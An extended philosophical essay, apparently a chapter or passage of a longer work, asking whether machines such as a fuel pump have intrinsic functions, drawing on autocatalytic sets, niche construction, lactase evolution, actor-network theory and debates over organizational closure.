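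A thing can reproduce without doing most of the building itself. Viruses do almost none of it. A virus particle is little more than a set of genes in a protein coat, and it can't make proteins or obtain energy. The cell it infects provides the materials, the energy and the machinery that makes the new coats. Biologists still say that viruses reproduce, because the old virus's genes determine what the new ones are like. If a mutation changes the coat, the virus's descendants inherit the change.

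A steam engine doesn't pass on changes in this way. If a mechanic files down a valve in one engine, the next engine from the factory has an ordinary valve, because the workers follow the drawings. A door key is more like a virus. The locksmith uses the old key to guide the cutter, so a wrong notch in the old key also appears in the new one.

| Parent | What supplies the pattern | What does the building | Does a change in the parent reach its offspring? |
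|---|---|---|---|
| Red clover | The parents' genes | The plant, after a bee brings pollen | Yes, if it changes the genes in the pollen or egg |
| Virus | The virus's genes | The infected cell | Yes, if it changes the genes |
| Door key | The old key's outline | A locksmith and a cutting machine | Yes, if it changes the outline |
| Steam engine | Drawings | Workers and machine tools | Only if someone changes the drawings |

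A thing can literally reproduce even if others do nearly all the work, as long as it determines what its offspring is like. By this test, a key reproduces when someone cuts a copy from it, but a steam engine doesn't, because engineers build the next one from a design. It is more plausible that the design reproduces, since engineers copy it, alter it and copy the altered version. The distinction between a machine and its design is less clear when a machine shapes its successor, as when AI systems help to train other AI systems.

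Logan (2015), in *The Teleodynamics of Culture, Language, Organization, Science, Economics and Technology (CLOSET)*, calls technology an "obligate symbiont", meaning that it can't survive without its human hosts. Logan argues that technology maintains and reproduces itself, except that it depends on people for energy. But people supply much more than energy. For example, people have to build each new solar-powered pump, even though the pump runs on sunlight.

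Even if machines did reproduce, their parts wouldn't automatically have intrinsic functions. A virus particle reproduces but does nothing to repair itself, and a mule maintains itself for decades but almost never has offspring. Butler's example is more useful for showing that a loop can pass through another species. The bee helps clover reproduce, and the clover's nectar feeds the bee. The power station and the repair crew in the model town similarly support each other, through wages and repairs.

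### Sets whose members make one another

Butler's comparison of an engine to a city suggests looking for groups of machines that together make all their members. Chemists have produced groups of molecules that work this way. In a piece for the United Nations, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman describes nine small proteins in Gonen Ashkenasy's laboratory. Each one speeds up the formation of the next in a circle, and none speeds up its own.

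The nine proteins form an autocatalytic set. A catalyst is something that speeds up a reaction without being used up, and in an autocatalytic set the reactions help to produce the catalysts they depend on. Researchers have several definitions of autocatalysis and sometimes confuse them, as *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* (2026) points out. Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012), in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets*, begin with a "food set" of molecules that the environment supplies freely. They call a group of reactions autocatalytic if:

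1. at least one molecule involved in the group catalyses each reaction, and
2. the group's own reactions can make all the ingredients and catalysts it needs, starting from the food set.

In their model, strings of 0s and 1s stand for molecules, and all strings of one or two digits are food. One reaction joins 10 and 0 to make 100, with 01100 as its catalyst. Another joins 01 and 100 to make 01100, with 0 as its catalyst. The first reaction therefore supplies an ingredient of its own catalyst. It has to happen slowly without the catalyst at least once, and after that the two reactions can keep each other going.

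The definition is easier to satisfy than this example suggests, because food can also act as a catalyst. Hordijk and colleagues count a single reaction that joins 10 and 1, with 0 as the catalyst, as an autocatalytic set, although all three molecules come from the environment. The reaction's product doesn't help make anything, so this set has no organizational closure.

Hordijk and colleagues speculate that the economy may be an autocatalytic set. Raw materials would be the ingredients, and hammers, conveyor belts and factory machines would be catalysts made by other production processes. They don't list workers among the catalysts. If workers count as food, meaning inputs the set doesn't have to produce, the economy could meet the definition without feeding, housing or training anyone. If they are instead catalysts that the economy has to produce, the model must also include homes, farms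 and schools.

Kauffman had included a person in an earlier example. In *Sub- And Supracritical Economic Webs And Growth* (2011), he imagines cooking pork stew in a pig's bladder by dropping in hot stones, which he lifts with two sticks tied together. He calls this a "collectively auto-technological set, including my own labor", since he has to tie the sticks. Nothing in the example produces the cook or the pig, although eating the stew would help to maintain the cook.

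*Multiple Timescale Dynamics in Economic Production Networks*, by Ponzi, Yasutomi and Kaneko, treats both people and machines as catalysts. In its example of a bakery, dough, a baker and an oven go in, and bread, the baker and the oven come out. The model builds on the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of economic growth, which includes people's upkeep in the system by counting the necessities that workers consume as inputs to production. But von Neumann also assumed that the supply of labour could expand without limit, so the time needed to raise new workers does not constrain growth in his theory.

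### Loops in patent records

In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2017) looked for autocatalytic structure in patents from 1980 to 2011. The patents belonged to about 500,000 firms in more than 3,000 regions of 39 countries. Patent offices sort inventions into technological fields, and the main analysis used 121 of these. A region counted as specializing in a field if the field made up a larger share of the region's patents than of all patents.

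They then estimated the chance that a region specializing in field i in one year would specialize in field j the next:

B<sub>ij</sub> = (1 / u<sub>i</sub>) × Σ<sub>r</sub> [M<sub>ri</sub>(t) × M<sub>rj</sub>(t+1) / d<sub>r</sub>(t+1)]

Here M<sub>ri</sub> is 1 if region r specializes in field i and 0 otherwise, u<sub>i</sub> is the number of regions that specialize in field i in year t, and d<sub>r</sub> is the number of fields region r specializes in. Dividing by d<sub>r</sub> gives less weight to regions that specialize in almost everything. For each pair of years, the researchers compared the results with 1,000 random networks and kept only the links that were stronger than expected by chance.

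They defined an autocatalytic set as a group of fields in which each field receives at least one link from a field in the group. The core consists of fields on closed loops, and the periphery consists of fields that the core feeds but that don't feed back into it. This definition is weaker than the one for chemical reactions because it doesn't require the group to make anything from basic inputs.

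In the early 1980s, the set consisted almost entirely of chemistry and metallurgy and accounted for about 10% of patents. By the last decade of the data, it accounted for almost 80%, although it contained just over half the fields. It had spread to every broad area of technology except textiles and paper. At the start, fields outside the set had about half as many patents on average as fields inside it, and by 2011 they had about a tenth as many.

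Napolitano and colleagues conclude that fields in the set reinforce one another's growth. That is plausible, but a link shows only that specialization in one field tends to come before specialization in another in the same region. A new university department or a government subsidy could encourage one field and then the other. The paper's random networks account for how many fields a region specializes in and how common each field is, but not for such shared causes.

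People don't appear as nodes in this network. Firms determine where each patent belongs on the map, and inventors do the work that the links summarize. The links also concern new inventions, not the upkeep of machines. A patent on a better turbine may lead to a patent on a better generator even if nobody maintains the existing turbines. So the study doesn't show that technology has organizational closure, with or without people.

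### Models that count goods

Kauffman and Hordijk also worked with the economist Roger Koppl on how technologies multiply. In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) model new goods as combinations and modifications of old ones. They tested the model on 2,000 years of world GDP data and on US patents from 1835 to 2010. The model produces a long period of little change followed by an explosion in the number of goods. They identify this explosion with the Industrial Revolution.

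A simplified calculation shows why growth accelerates. Suppose one in every thousand possible pairs of goods yields a useful new good. A society with 100 goods has 4,950 pairs and gets about five new goods from them. A society with 1,000 goods has 499,500 pairs and gets about 500.

In a separate paper, Hordijk, Kauffman and Koppl combined this kind of model with the theory of autocatalytic sets. They found that the model's networks of goods were likely to contain such sets. This makes it less surprising that an economy might contain one, but a simulation of goods can't establish that machines and people maintain one another.

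*On the emergence of ecological and economic niches* (2020) draws a stronger conclusion from similar reasoning, that technological change "is not something we do; rather, it happens to us". Counting goods can't establish this, because somebody has to try the combinations, judge which are useful and make them. The one-in-a-thousand figure in the simplified calculation depends on people doing all of this work. If everyone stopped inventing, the number of possible pairs would stay the same but no new goods would appear.

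*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) gives people a larger role by including a society's changing needs, problems and goals. Technologies and goals evolve together, and a society has to produce enough resources to maintain its technology. This makes long-term growth difficult, because a society that can't produce enough may get stuck permanently. Unlike the patent network, the model includes upkeep, but it leaves out the work people do to keep the machines running.

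## Artifacts as extensions of the human organism

Butler's second writer counted machines as limbs of the people who use them. Some biologists have since taken a similar view of the things animals build, treating a beaver's dam as part of how the beaver stays alive or spreads its genes. If the same is true of human artifacts, a fuel pump could have a function because it extends the people who make and use it.

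### Genes that build dams

An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as the length of its legs. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins argued that biologists had no good reason to limit the phenotype to the body. If a gene variant makes beavers build slightly higher dams, the ponds behind them are deeper, and the lodge entrances stay under water, where wolves can't easily reach them. More of the young survive, and many of them carry the same variant. Selection then shapes the dam as it shapes the beaver's flat tail.

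In 2004 Dawkins stressed that a structure counts as an extended phenotype only if differences between such structures reflect genetic differences, and if those differences can affect whether the gene variants responsible spread or die out. An architect's buildings don't count, because a good design doesn't make the architect's own gene variants any more likely to spread than a bad one does.

A fuel pump fails on both points. Two manufacturers' pumps differ because their drawings differ, and engineers can switch drawings without any genetic change. Even if some gene variant made engineers better at designing pumps, the benefit would go mainly to strangers who buy cars, whereas a dam protects its builder's own family. A few human artifacts might pass. If inherited differences in dexterity made some people's fish traps better, and their children ate more as a result, selection could act on those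 genes through the traps. But traps can also improve without such genetic differences, because people copy good traps.

Copying can give an artifact a function even if it fails Dawkins's test. Greif (2015), in *What is the extension of the extended mind?*, applies Millikan's selected-effect theory to things outside the body. A spider often loses its web, but webs can still have a function if their usefulness to earlier spiders helps explain why spiders can make them. The theory also covers forms that people reproduce, such as tools and words. Engineers keep copying pumps that moved petrol well, so moving petrol can be a pump's function in this sense. Because that function depends on the design's history, a pump would have it even if nobody ever repaired the car.

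### Surroundings as an inheritance

Dawkins's test excludes most of what organisms do to the places they live in. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman call all of it niche construction, which they define as any change organisms make to their own or other organisms' surroundings through their metabolism, activities or choices. They use the term ecological inheritance for changes that last long enough for later generations to inherit them. The altered surroundings affect which descendants survive, so organisms partly direct the later evolution of their own lineage.

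Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005), in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, give the example of three species of tree frog that keep their eggs moist in summer. One lays its eggs in water, another lays them in a tree and urinates on them, and the third builds a nest of mucus bubbles. In all three, the parents' behaviour removes the selection that would otherwise favour water-resistant eggs. This differs from the traditional picture, which Laland and Sterelny (2006) illustrate with George Williams's remark that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa".

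Tools and buildings fit into this scheme. A review of the three biologists' 2003 book in Times Higher Education mentions clothes, roofs, wheels and computers. Semioticon's *Niche Construction* treats skills and personal artifacts as cultural inheritance, and environmental changes passed from one generation to the next as ecological inheritance. A carpenter's saw would then be cultural inheritance, and a town's drains ecological inheritance. Genetic variation need not explain why one town has better drains than another.

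But niche construction is too broad to serve as a theory of function. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) counts even a decomposing corpse as constructing a niche, because it changes the chemistry of the soil. Snails in the Negev desert swallow rock to reach the lichens they eat, which grow just under the surface of limestone. Laland and colleagues report that the snails break down about a tonne of rock per hectare each year, which makes enough soil to affect the whole desert ecosystem. The soil is a side effect of feeding. Unless it helps to maintain the snails, it has no function for them on the organizational account. Similarly, a town's drains and its polluted river are both niche construction, but only the drains help to maintain the townspeople.

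Biologists also disagree about how much the idea adds to evolutionary theory. Dawkins called niche construction "a phrase that should be abandoned forthwith". In the 2014 paper, four sceptics debate Laland and compare niche construction to a change in climate. They argue that both can alter which genes do well, but that natural selection produces the adaptations. Laland replies that the climate usually changes independently of a population, whereas constructed surroundings change with the population that constructs them.

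Building seems to have had little influence on how fast spiders' bodies evolve. Wolff, Wierucka and colleagues (2021), in *Building behavior does not drive rates of phenotypic evolution in spiders*, compared lineages that use built structures with lineages that don't, and found that this difference explained little of the variation in the evolution of body form. Their result counts against sweeping claims for niche construction, though niche construction may still have large effects in particular cases.

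### How dairying changed human genes

Milk is one of the best-measured cases in humans. Babies produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, but most people make much less of it as adults. In populations with a long history of dairy farming, many adults carry a gene variant that keeps production going, a trait called lactase persistence. Scott-Phillips and colleagues explain that research has shown dairying came before the spread of the variant, though biologists long favoured the opposite hypothesis.

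*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) draws on 6,899 animal fat residues in pottery from 554 archaeological sites and DNA from 1,770 ancient people. Europeans used milk widely from the beginning of farming. The earliest known carrier of the main lactase persistence variant lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the variant remained rare until about 2000 BC. It now makes up about 75% of copies of the gene in the British Isles and 26% in Mediterranean Europe.

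The researchers estimate that selection favoured the variant by 1.1% to 1.7% per generation, assuming a generation of 28 years. If the ratio of this variant to the alternative rises by 1.5% every 28 years, it grows more than thirtyfold in 6,600 years, enough to take the variant from 1% of gene copies to about 25%.

*The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* reports a similar advantage of about 1.9%, with the variant starting to spread about 6,000 years ago. Other variants in the same stretch of DNA began to spread earlier, so a single mutation spreading in response to a new food doesn't fully explain the history. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) also reports signals of selection at the lactase gene, among others, in DNA from 15,836 ancient people.

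It is less certain why the variant helped. In the 2022 study, differences in milk use across times and places explained the variant's spread no better than constant selection did. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if selection followed swings in population size, a rough indicator of famine, than if selection was constant. They were 284 times more probable if it followed density of settlement, a rough indicator of exposure to disease. The researchers suggest that milk gave diarrhoea to some adults without the variant, which was a nuisance in good times but could kill people who were already starving or ill.

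*1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* raises the possibility that the benefit was calcium, because genes related to vitamin D, which helps the body absorb calcium, show signs of selection in the same period. But the 2022 study found almost no connection between the variant and vitamin D levels or bone density among living British people.

If the famine explanation is right, dairying changed human genes partly because milk was dangerous to some of the people who drank it. Inherited surroundings can therefore shape a lineage by harming its members as well as by helping them. A milk pot has an intrinsic function only if it helps maintain the people who make and replace such pots, so its effect on its users' descendants isn't enough to give it one.

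### Organs outside the body

In *The Extended Organism* (2000), the physiologist J. Scott Turner focused on what structures do for their builders within the builders' lifetimes, and argued that burrows and mounds can be external organs. Earthworms, for example, have bodies poorly suited to life on land, and dry soil holds water too tightly for them to absorb. Laland and colleagues, drawing on Turner, explain that burrowing weakens the soil's hold, so the worms can take in water and avoid drying out. The worked soil therefore does some of what kidneys do in other land animals. Turner also compared the mounds of certain African termites to lungs, because the mounds' passages help the colony exchange stale air for fresh.

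Part of an organism need not be living tissue, as organs are. A snail's shell is mostly dead mineral, but it is still part of the snail, which makes and mends it. That a mound is made of soil therefore matters less than whether the mound and its builder maintain each other.

A beaver dam meets all three conditions of 2009, provided that the system consists of the beaver family and what it builds. The dam acts as a constraint because it holds back a stream while changing very little itself. It helps the beavers survive by keeping the lodge entrance under water. The beavers in turn build the dam and plug its leaks, using teeth and muscles that they keep only by staying alive. The dam, the lodge and the teeth also do different jobs. A termite mound meets the conditions in the same way, with the colony as the builder. Frogs benefit from the beavers' pond too, but they do nothing to maintain the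 dam, so for them it is merely useful.

This is a difficulty for Nicholson's argument about machines, because neither a dam nor a car can repair itself. Gambarotto and Mossio could reply that a mechanic expects the fuel pump to work, whereas a beaver may plug a leak without knowing what the pond is for. But then the dam would lose its intrinsic function if the beaver came to understand the pond, even if the dam kept working exactly as before.

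### Coats, hearths and hospitals

A coat that its wearer sews and mends passes the test about as easily as a dam. It slows heat loss, which helps the wearer survive the winter and keep mending it. A cooking hearth passes if the household that eats from it also built and maintains it, since cooking makes many foods safer and easier to digest.

Being inside the body is neither necessary nor sufficient for an artifact to have an intrinsic function. A pacemaker sits in the patient's chest, but the patient's body doesn't make it, and surgeons have to replace it when the battery runs down. If the system is the patient alone, the pacemaker is useful but has no intrinsic function. The same is true of a coat bought from a shop, unless the system also includes the people and machines that made it.

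A hospital depends on an even larger system. A surgeon may save a farmer whose crops feed the surgeon, but building and maintaining the hospital also takes builders, nurses, suppliers and taxpayers. This system is more like a termite colony than a beaver family, except that termites in a colony are mostly close relatives, whereas strangers run a hospital for pay. The hospital may also treat a dying patient who will never again contribute to its upkeep. Caring for that patient is plainly part of the hospital's purpose, but it is hard to count as maintaining the system that maintains the hospital.

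### Whose survival the machine supports

A system large enough to include hospitals and coat factories contains much the same people and machines as the self-maintaining town, but the idea that artifacts extend organisms implies a different view of who benefits. For Turner, a structure serves the living things that build it, and for Dawkins it serves their genes. On either view, the artifact has no interests of its own, so a dam that rots after its beavers abandon the valley has not been harmed. In a closed human-machine system, by contrast, the parts serve to maintain the whole organization, which can replace its people as well as its machines.

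A single machine can therefore do well on one view and badly on the other. Suppose a cotton mill has a carding machine, which combs raw cotton into loose strands and fills the air with dust that ruins the workers' lungs. Like the slot machine, it earns its own upkeep, and it also earns enough to replace workers who fall ill, so it performs well as part of a closed system. But it is a very poor extension of the workers, since the wages feed them while the dust destroys their lungs. Yet the owner's family may live comfortably on the profits and pay for the machine's upkeep, as beavers maintain their dam. So anyone who calls the machine an extension of the human organism has to say which humans it extends, because it may support some people's lives by shortening others'.

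## Actor-network theory and distributed agency without a closed whole

One has to decide whose system the carding machine belongs to before one can say what it is for. Actor-network theory is a way of studying people and machines without making that decision. The French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour developed it in the 1980s with the British sociologist John Law. They agree that people and machines depend on one another almost everywhere, but they follow these links one at a time and don't assume that the links add up to a system. Unlike Luhmann, who drew a boundary that left machines outside society, they include machines and draw no boundary in advance.

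### How a door-closer takes over a porter's work

In his 1992 essay *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour uses a notice in a Paris building to explain how work passes between people and things. Someone had put it up on a freezing day to say that the "groom" (which in French can mean an automatic door-closer) was on strike and to beg people to keep the door closed.

Without a door, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again. A hinge reduces that labour to a push. Latour calls this replacement of a large effort by a small one "delegation", and says the carpenter has delegated the work to the hinge. But visitors forget to shut doors. The management could hire a porter, who needs wages and may wander off, or fit a strong spring, which slams the door in people's faces. A hydraulic piston is gentler, because it stores energy from each visitor's push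 and releases it slowly. It also makes the door harder to open, so Latour's grandmother and small nephews couldn't get through such a door without help.

The porter, the hinge, the spring and the piston are all actants, Latour's word for anything that acts. He reserves "actor" for whatever people treat as the source of an action. For example, the actor on a sixteenth-century roasting spit in Beaune is a little mechanical man that seems to turn the handle, although a heavy stone that the cook has wound up turns the spit.

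Engineers can also delegate a police officer's work to a speed bump, which the French call a "laid policeman". Drivers then slow down to protect their car's suspension rather than to obey the law, as they would for an officer.

Delegation changes who does the upkeep and when. A hinge needs occasional oil, whereas a porter who has been reliable for two months may still fail the next day. Labels on a photocopier divide the upkeep: any user can add paper, a secretary adds the toner, and only a technician opens the sealed parts. Latour mocks moralists who call machines autonomous and overlook "the throngs of humans necessary to keep a machine alive". He therefore accepts Nicholson's point that people maintain machines, but he sees no reason to draw a boundary that excludes those people.

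### Scallops, fishermen and three biologists

In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) shows how a network of this kind forms and breaks down. In the 1970s, scallops were becoming scarcer in St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. Three marine biologists had seen scallop farmers in Japan hang net bags, or collectors, in the sea, where the larvae anchored themselves and grew safe from predators. Nobody knew whether the French species would do the same.

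Latour uses "translation" as another word for delegation, but Callon gives it a wider meaning. It is the process by which someone gets others to take up roles in a project and comes to speak for them. Callon divides it into four moments, which can overlap:

1. Problematization: the biologists defined the problem so that everyone needed their answer. The fishermen's future income, other scientists' knowledge and the scallops' survival all seemed to depend on whether the larvae would anchor.
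2. Interessement: they placed something between each ally and whatever might draw it away. The bags kept larvae from starfish, currents and dredges, while graphs of falling stocks helped to persuade the fishermen's representatives.
3. Enrolment: the allies took up their roles, often after adjustments. The larvae anchored better where tidal currents were weak, and the scallops grew more slowly on straw. Other scientists accepted the results on condition that the biologists acknowledged earlier work.
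4. Mobilization: a few came to represent many. At a meeting in Brest in November 1974, the biologists spoke for all the scallops in the bay on the strength of about a hundred larvae, and for all the fishermen on the strength of a few delegates.

In the following years the collectors stayed empty. The biologists had moved the scallops from the first batch to a protected area of the seabed, but one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged them up, abandoning the long-term plan for one good catch. The biologists' director and funders began to have doubts. Callon's account ends with the three biologists redesigning their collectors and campaigning to educate the fishermen.

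Callon writes of scallop larvae that "refuse" to enter the bags and fishermen who disown their delegates. He is following his principle of generalized symmetry, which requires an observer to describe nature and society in the same vocabulary. He isn't claiming that scallops deliberate, and he leaves open what mechanism underlies their drive to survive.

If the restocking had worked, the fishermen might have paid for new collectors out of their catches. The collectors would then have helped to maintain the stock, the stock would have maintained the fishermen's trade, and the trade would have maintained the collectors. The organizational account could have given the collectors an intrinsic function only once this loop had closed, and it doesn't explain how such a loop gets started. Callon's study is useful for that earlier stage because it identifies the links that failed. The larvae stopped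 anchoring, and separately the fishermen stopped waiting.

### A water pump with several boundaries

The Zimbabwe Bush Pump is a hand pump for village wells. According to Akvopedia's *Bush pump*, each one serves about 300 people. In *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump*, Mol and de Laet (2000) call the pump "fluid", meaning that its boundaries, working order and even maker are not sharply fixed.

The pump's narrowest boundary includes only the lever, the rods and the other mechanical parts. But the water won't stay clean unless a concrete slab stops dirty water from draining back into the well, so a pump that protects health has to include the slab. Mol and de Laet also consider a wider boundary that includes the village, whose people help to sink the well and look after the pump. They also treat the pump as part of building the nation, because the government promotes it as a national standard.

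No single person or group keeps the Zimbabwe Bush Pump working. Villagers look after it daily, but Akvopedia recommends well-trained area mechanics for installation, and repairs need lifting tackle. According to GOAL's *Annex 1 SAZS 881 2013 Bush Pump Zimbabwe Standard Specification* (2013), the parts of the original pump were bolted together. In the 1960s Cecil Anderson redesigned it with welded parts, but kept the hardwood block, the strong stand and the steel handle. He also fixed the stand to the well's casing with two large U-bolts, so that mechanics could take the pump to a district workshop. Peter Morgan, who developed the later "B" type, didn't patent it and gave much of the credit to others. Trade policy helped too. Press Portal's *FLUID OR FROZEN Zimbabwe Bush Pump and the PlayPump* reports that Zimbabwe refused to waive import duties on the PlayPump, a rival powered by children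 on a roundabout.

Failure is also a matter of degree. Mol and de Laet point out that a pump may supply water without improving anyone's health, or may improve health only in the dry season. It may suit an extended family yet fail to bring a larger community together.

Some of the pump's limits are fixed. A manual on Oilfield Wiki specifies a 50 mm pipe for the "B" type because a narrower one doesn't leave the rod enough room to move freely. Akvopedia warns against using the pump in water with a pH below 6.5 because such water corrodes it. A seized rod or a corroded pipe is a fault wherever one draws the pump's boundary. Mol and de Laet also write openly of their love for the pump they studied. One success can't establish that adaptable devices last longer than rigid ones, and they say only that this "may well" be so.

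The organizational account can accommodate much of this, because it doesn't limit a part to one function. A pump that delivers dirty water could perform one function while failing at another. But a defender of the account would have to show how each function helps to maintain the people who maintain the pump. Mol and de Laet don't need to show this, because they never assume that the pump, the village and the nation form one self-maintaining system.

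### What a part can fail at without a whole

The organizational account explains a part by the whole that maintains it. In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) rejects explanations of this form. He argues that sociologists need to explain society, whereas they often use it as a surrounding context to explain what people do. For him, "social" refers only to a trail of associations between unlike elements, such as laws, vaccines and people. If nothing exists beyond these associations, no larger organization sets a standard that a part could fail to meet.

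Latour has a good reason for this refusal. Anyone who begins with a whole is likely to assume that its parts do what it needs, and so may not check whether they do. Suppose a sociologist had begun by treating the St Brieuc fishing industry as a self-maintaining system. The industry needed scallops, so the fishermen's role would have been to conserve them, and the Christmas Eve catch would have looked like a malfunction. But the fishermen had not yet accepted that role. Callon says that enrolment doesn't presuppose a society with ready-made roles. The biologists' project tested, among other things, whether the fishermen were a group with shared long-term interests.

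This is a strong objection to Haff's rule that every system acts to ensure its own survival, but a weaker one to closure of constraints, because closure is a pattern in the links and not an extra force behind them. Someone could trace the associations around a power station as Latour recommends and find that they form a loop. Latour could still deny that the loop sets a standard for its members, but he would need a further argument.

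The refusal makes malfunction hard to explain. To find a thing's function, Latour recommends imagining it gone and listing what people or other things would have to do in its place. Without the door-closer, somebody would have to shut the door. But Latour's grandmother could also get in more easily, and furniture removers would have less trouble. The test counts every difference the closer makes, so it can't separate the closer's function from its side effects. The test works even less well for a broken closer, because removing it would change almost nothing, which leaves no function that the closer could be failing to perform. Yet in the Paris building the spring had failed while the piston still worked, and a mechanic would have known which one to replace.

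Latour could answer that the standard comes from a "program of action", his term for the instructions that an analyst can read out of a device. The people who installed the closer wanted the door shut, and the closer stopped shutting it. But programs can conflict. Latour describes telling his garage to disconnect the sensor that kept warning him to fasten his seat belt. The manufacturer would then call the car defective, though Latour thought it had improved. Actor-network theory is good for describing such disagreements because it doesn't require the analyst to decide who is right.

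But such a standard depends on what somebody wants, so the function is extrinsic. Like Nicholson's critics, Latour puts the mechanic and the fuel pump in the same network, but he ends up with Nicholson's kind of function. The difficulty is worse for a heart, because it can fail even though no designer built a program into it.

### Whether sociologists can speak for scallops

In *Epistemological chicken* (1992), Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked both the door-closer and the scallop studies. They belong to a tradition that explains how scientists come to agree without assuming that the scientists are right. They argued that if the scallops' behaviour is part of the explanation, Callon has to know how the scallops behaved, which is a matter for marine biologists. On their argument, he must either defer to the scientists he is studying or speak about scallops without the expertise. Collins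 also objected to the method of imagining things gone, and Latour concedes in a note that it has dangers.

In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) understand their critics to be accusing them of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism, and reply that their programme is the only way out of the critics' quandary. Callon's scallop paper offers material for such a reply. He reports how the biologists counted the larvae, who accepted the count and how the claim that larvae anchor later lost support, without declaring that they really do. Explaining everything by social causes is no safer, since sociologists disagree about classes and norms at least as much as biologists disagree about larvae.

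This defends Callon's account of the controversy, but he also uses the empty collectors to explain why the project faltered, and he knows about those from the biologists. This is a problem only if sociologists should never rely on the science they study. Anyone who wants to know whether machines and people maintain one another has to rely on it. For example, an engineer can establish whether a power station's drains keep a pump hall dry, and neutrality about engineers can't replace that evidence.

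### Consequences without agency

Alf Hornborg objects to attributing agency to artifacts, partly on political grounds. In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017), he argues that exploitative and unsustainable relations of power stay hidden unless people distinguish subjects from objects and society from nature. A speed bump slows cars, but only the people who ordered it intended to slow them. Hornborg thinks the line between sentient and non-sentient things should be refined rather than erased.

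Marxists use the word "fetishism" for crediting things with powers that come from relations among people. According to *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, posthumanists, who reject a sharp divide between people and other things, find this idea condescending, whereas Marxists think it can help set people free. The two sides share some political aims. Hornborg (2021) acknowledges that most defenders of "object agency" want to combat the domination and neocolonialism they blame on modern distinctions.

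An actor-network theorist can reply that "actant" never implied feelings or intentions. Latour took the term from semiotics, the study of signs, where it covers anything that acts. Tracing actants can also expose power. Latour shows that a heavy door shuts out the very old and the very young, and Callon wanted to explain how a few people gain the right to speak for many.

The reply resolves much of the disagreement about agency, but not the part about responsibility. Callon's vocabulary treats starfish and fishermen alike as threats to the scallops, although only the fishermen could have kept to an agreement. Similarly, the carding machine damages the workers' lungs, but its owner could pay for ventilation. Hornborg is right that an analysis of power needs to distinguish those who can be held responsible from everything else involved. A theory of function doesn't need this distinction, because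 a heart has a function without having intentions. A fuel pump could therefore have an intrinsic function even if it lacked agency.

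## Whether closure is a fact or depends on where the boundary is drawn

Defenders of the organizational account have to decide which system a fuel pump belongs to, while actor-network theorists can describe the pump's connections without doing so. On the organizational account, the pump has an intrinsic function only if some closed system contains it. If closure depends on how an investigator chooses to describe things, the function does too, and it is hard to see how it could still be intrinsic.

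### Gas leaks and panic attacks

The philosopher Justin Garson objects that the organizational account is too liberal because it attributes functions to things that plainly have none. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, discusses two of Garson's examples. One is a version of Boorse's leaking hose, which persists because it knocks people out. The other is panic disorder, in which each attack makes further attacks more likely by leaving the person more nervous and affecting the adrenal glands. The attacks therefore help the disorder persist, yet most people would call it a malfunction.

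Rider replies that Garson has simplified the account. In Garson's version, a trait has a function if its effect helps the trait persist or multiply. The full account also requires the system to produce and maintain its parts. Mossio and Moreno illustrate the difference with balls that bounce forever around a frictionless billiard table. The motion keeps itself going, but it doesn't make or repair the balls. The gas leak doesn't make or repair the hose either, so it fails the requirement.

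Panic disorder is harder to exclude, because the attacks do change the body that produces them. Rider draws on Moreno and Mossio's idea that some processes in the body regulate others. A nervous system that signals danger when there is none is regulating the heart and adrenal glands badly, so it is malfunctioning. Rider also cites a rule that a group of parts has no closure of its own if it belongs to a larger closed system. Under this rule, the parts involved in a panic attack have functions only through what they do for the whole body.

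The slot machine, its owner, the mechanic and their suppliers seemed to form a closed loop. If that loop is part of a closed economy, then under this rule it has no separate closure, and taking players' money is the machine's function only if it helps maintain the economy. Applying the rule requires knowing where the larger system ends.

### Dividing a flame and merging reactions

Other critics deny that closure is objective. They argue that investigators can describe the same system as having more or fewer constraints, and that on a more thorough description even a candle flame has closure. In the 2013 version of the account, a flame exerts only one constraint. But someone could count two: the hot zone where wax vapour burns and the air current around it. Both keep their shape, while each bit of gas passes through in a moment. The hot zone drives the current by heating the air, and the current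 brings the oxygen that keeps the hot zone burning.

A defender can answer that these are two aspects of one pattern, but then needs a rule for counting patterns that doesn't also count the heart and blood vessels as one. *Life as Plasmas*, a 2026 paper, still uses closure to mark the step from a flame to a cell, but if the critics are right, closure alone can't mark it.

Treating separate processes as one can also produce closure. Brown and Vittadello (2024), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, represent processes as points and draw an arrow from one to another if the second wouldn't occur without the first and the two physically interact. In one of their chemical examples, reaction 1 enables reaction 2, which enables reaction 3, so there is no loop. But if an investigator treats reactions 1 and 3 as a single process, that process and reaction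 2 enable each other. Brown and Vittadello conclude that closure is "partially perspective dependent". They consider this an advantage, because investigators can learn about the system by comparing descriptions. They also stress that every arrow is a testable claim.

The loop in their example is misleading evidence of mutual maintenance, because nothing reaction 3 does helps reaction 1. The same mistake is easy to make about people and machines. People maintain machines and machines keep people alive, so a diagram with one point for people and one for machines contains a loop. A more detailed diagram would show that people also maintain machines that keep no one alive, such as a collector's car that never leaves the garage.

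### From what a system needs to what its parts ought to do

Even if closure is objective, Corti's objection that it doesn't imply any norms remains. *Organizational normativity and teleology* (Corti, 2023) gives the example of rain. There would be no rain without the sun's warmth, but few people would conclude that the sun ought to warm the sea.

Closure also requires the dependence to run both ways. If one part stopped helping to produce another, the second would disappear, and eventually so would the first. Corti replies that this is still only a claim about causes. If a single cause doesn't create a standard, a circle of causes doesn't obviously create one either. On this view, panic disorder shows a deeper problem than a badly drawn boundary, because no causal description of a loop determines what its parts ought to do.

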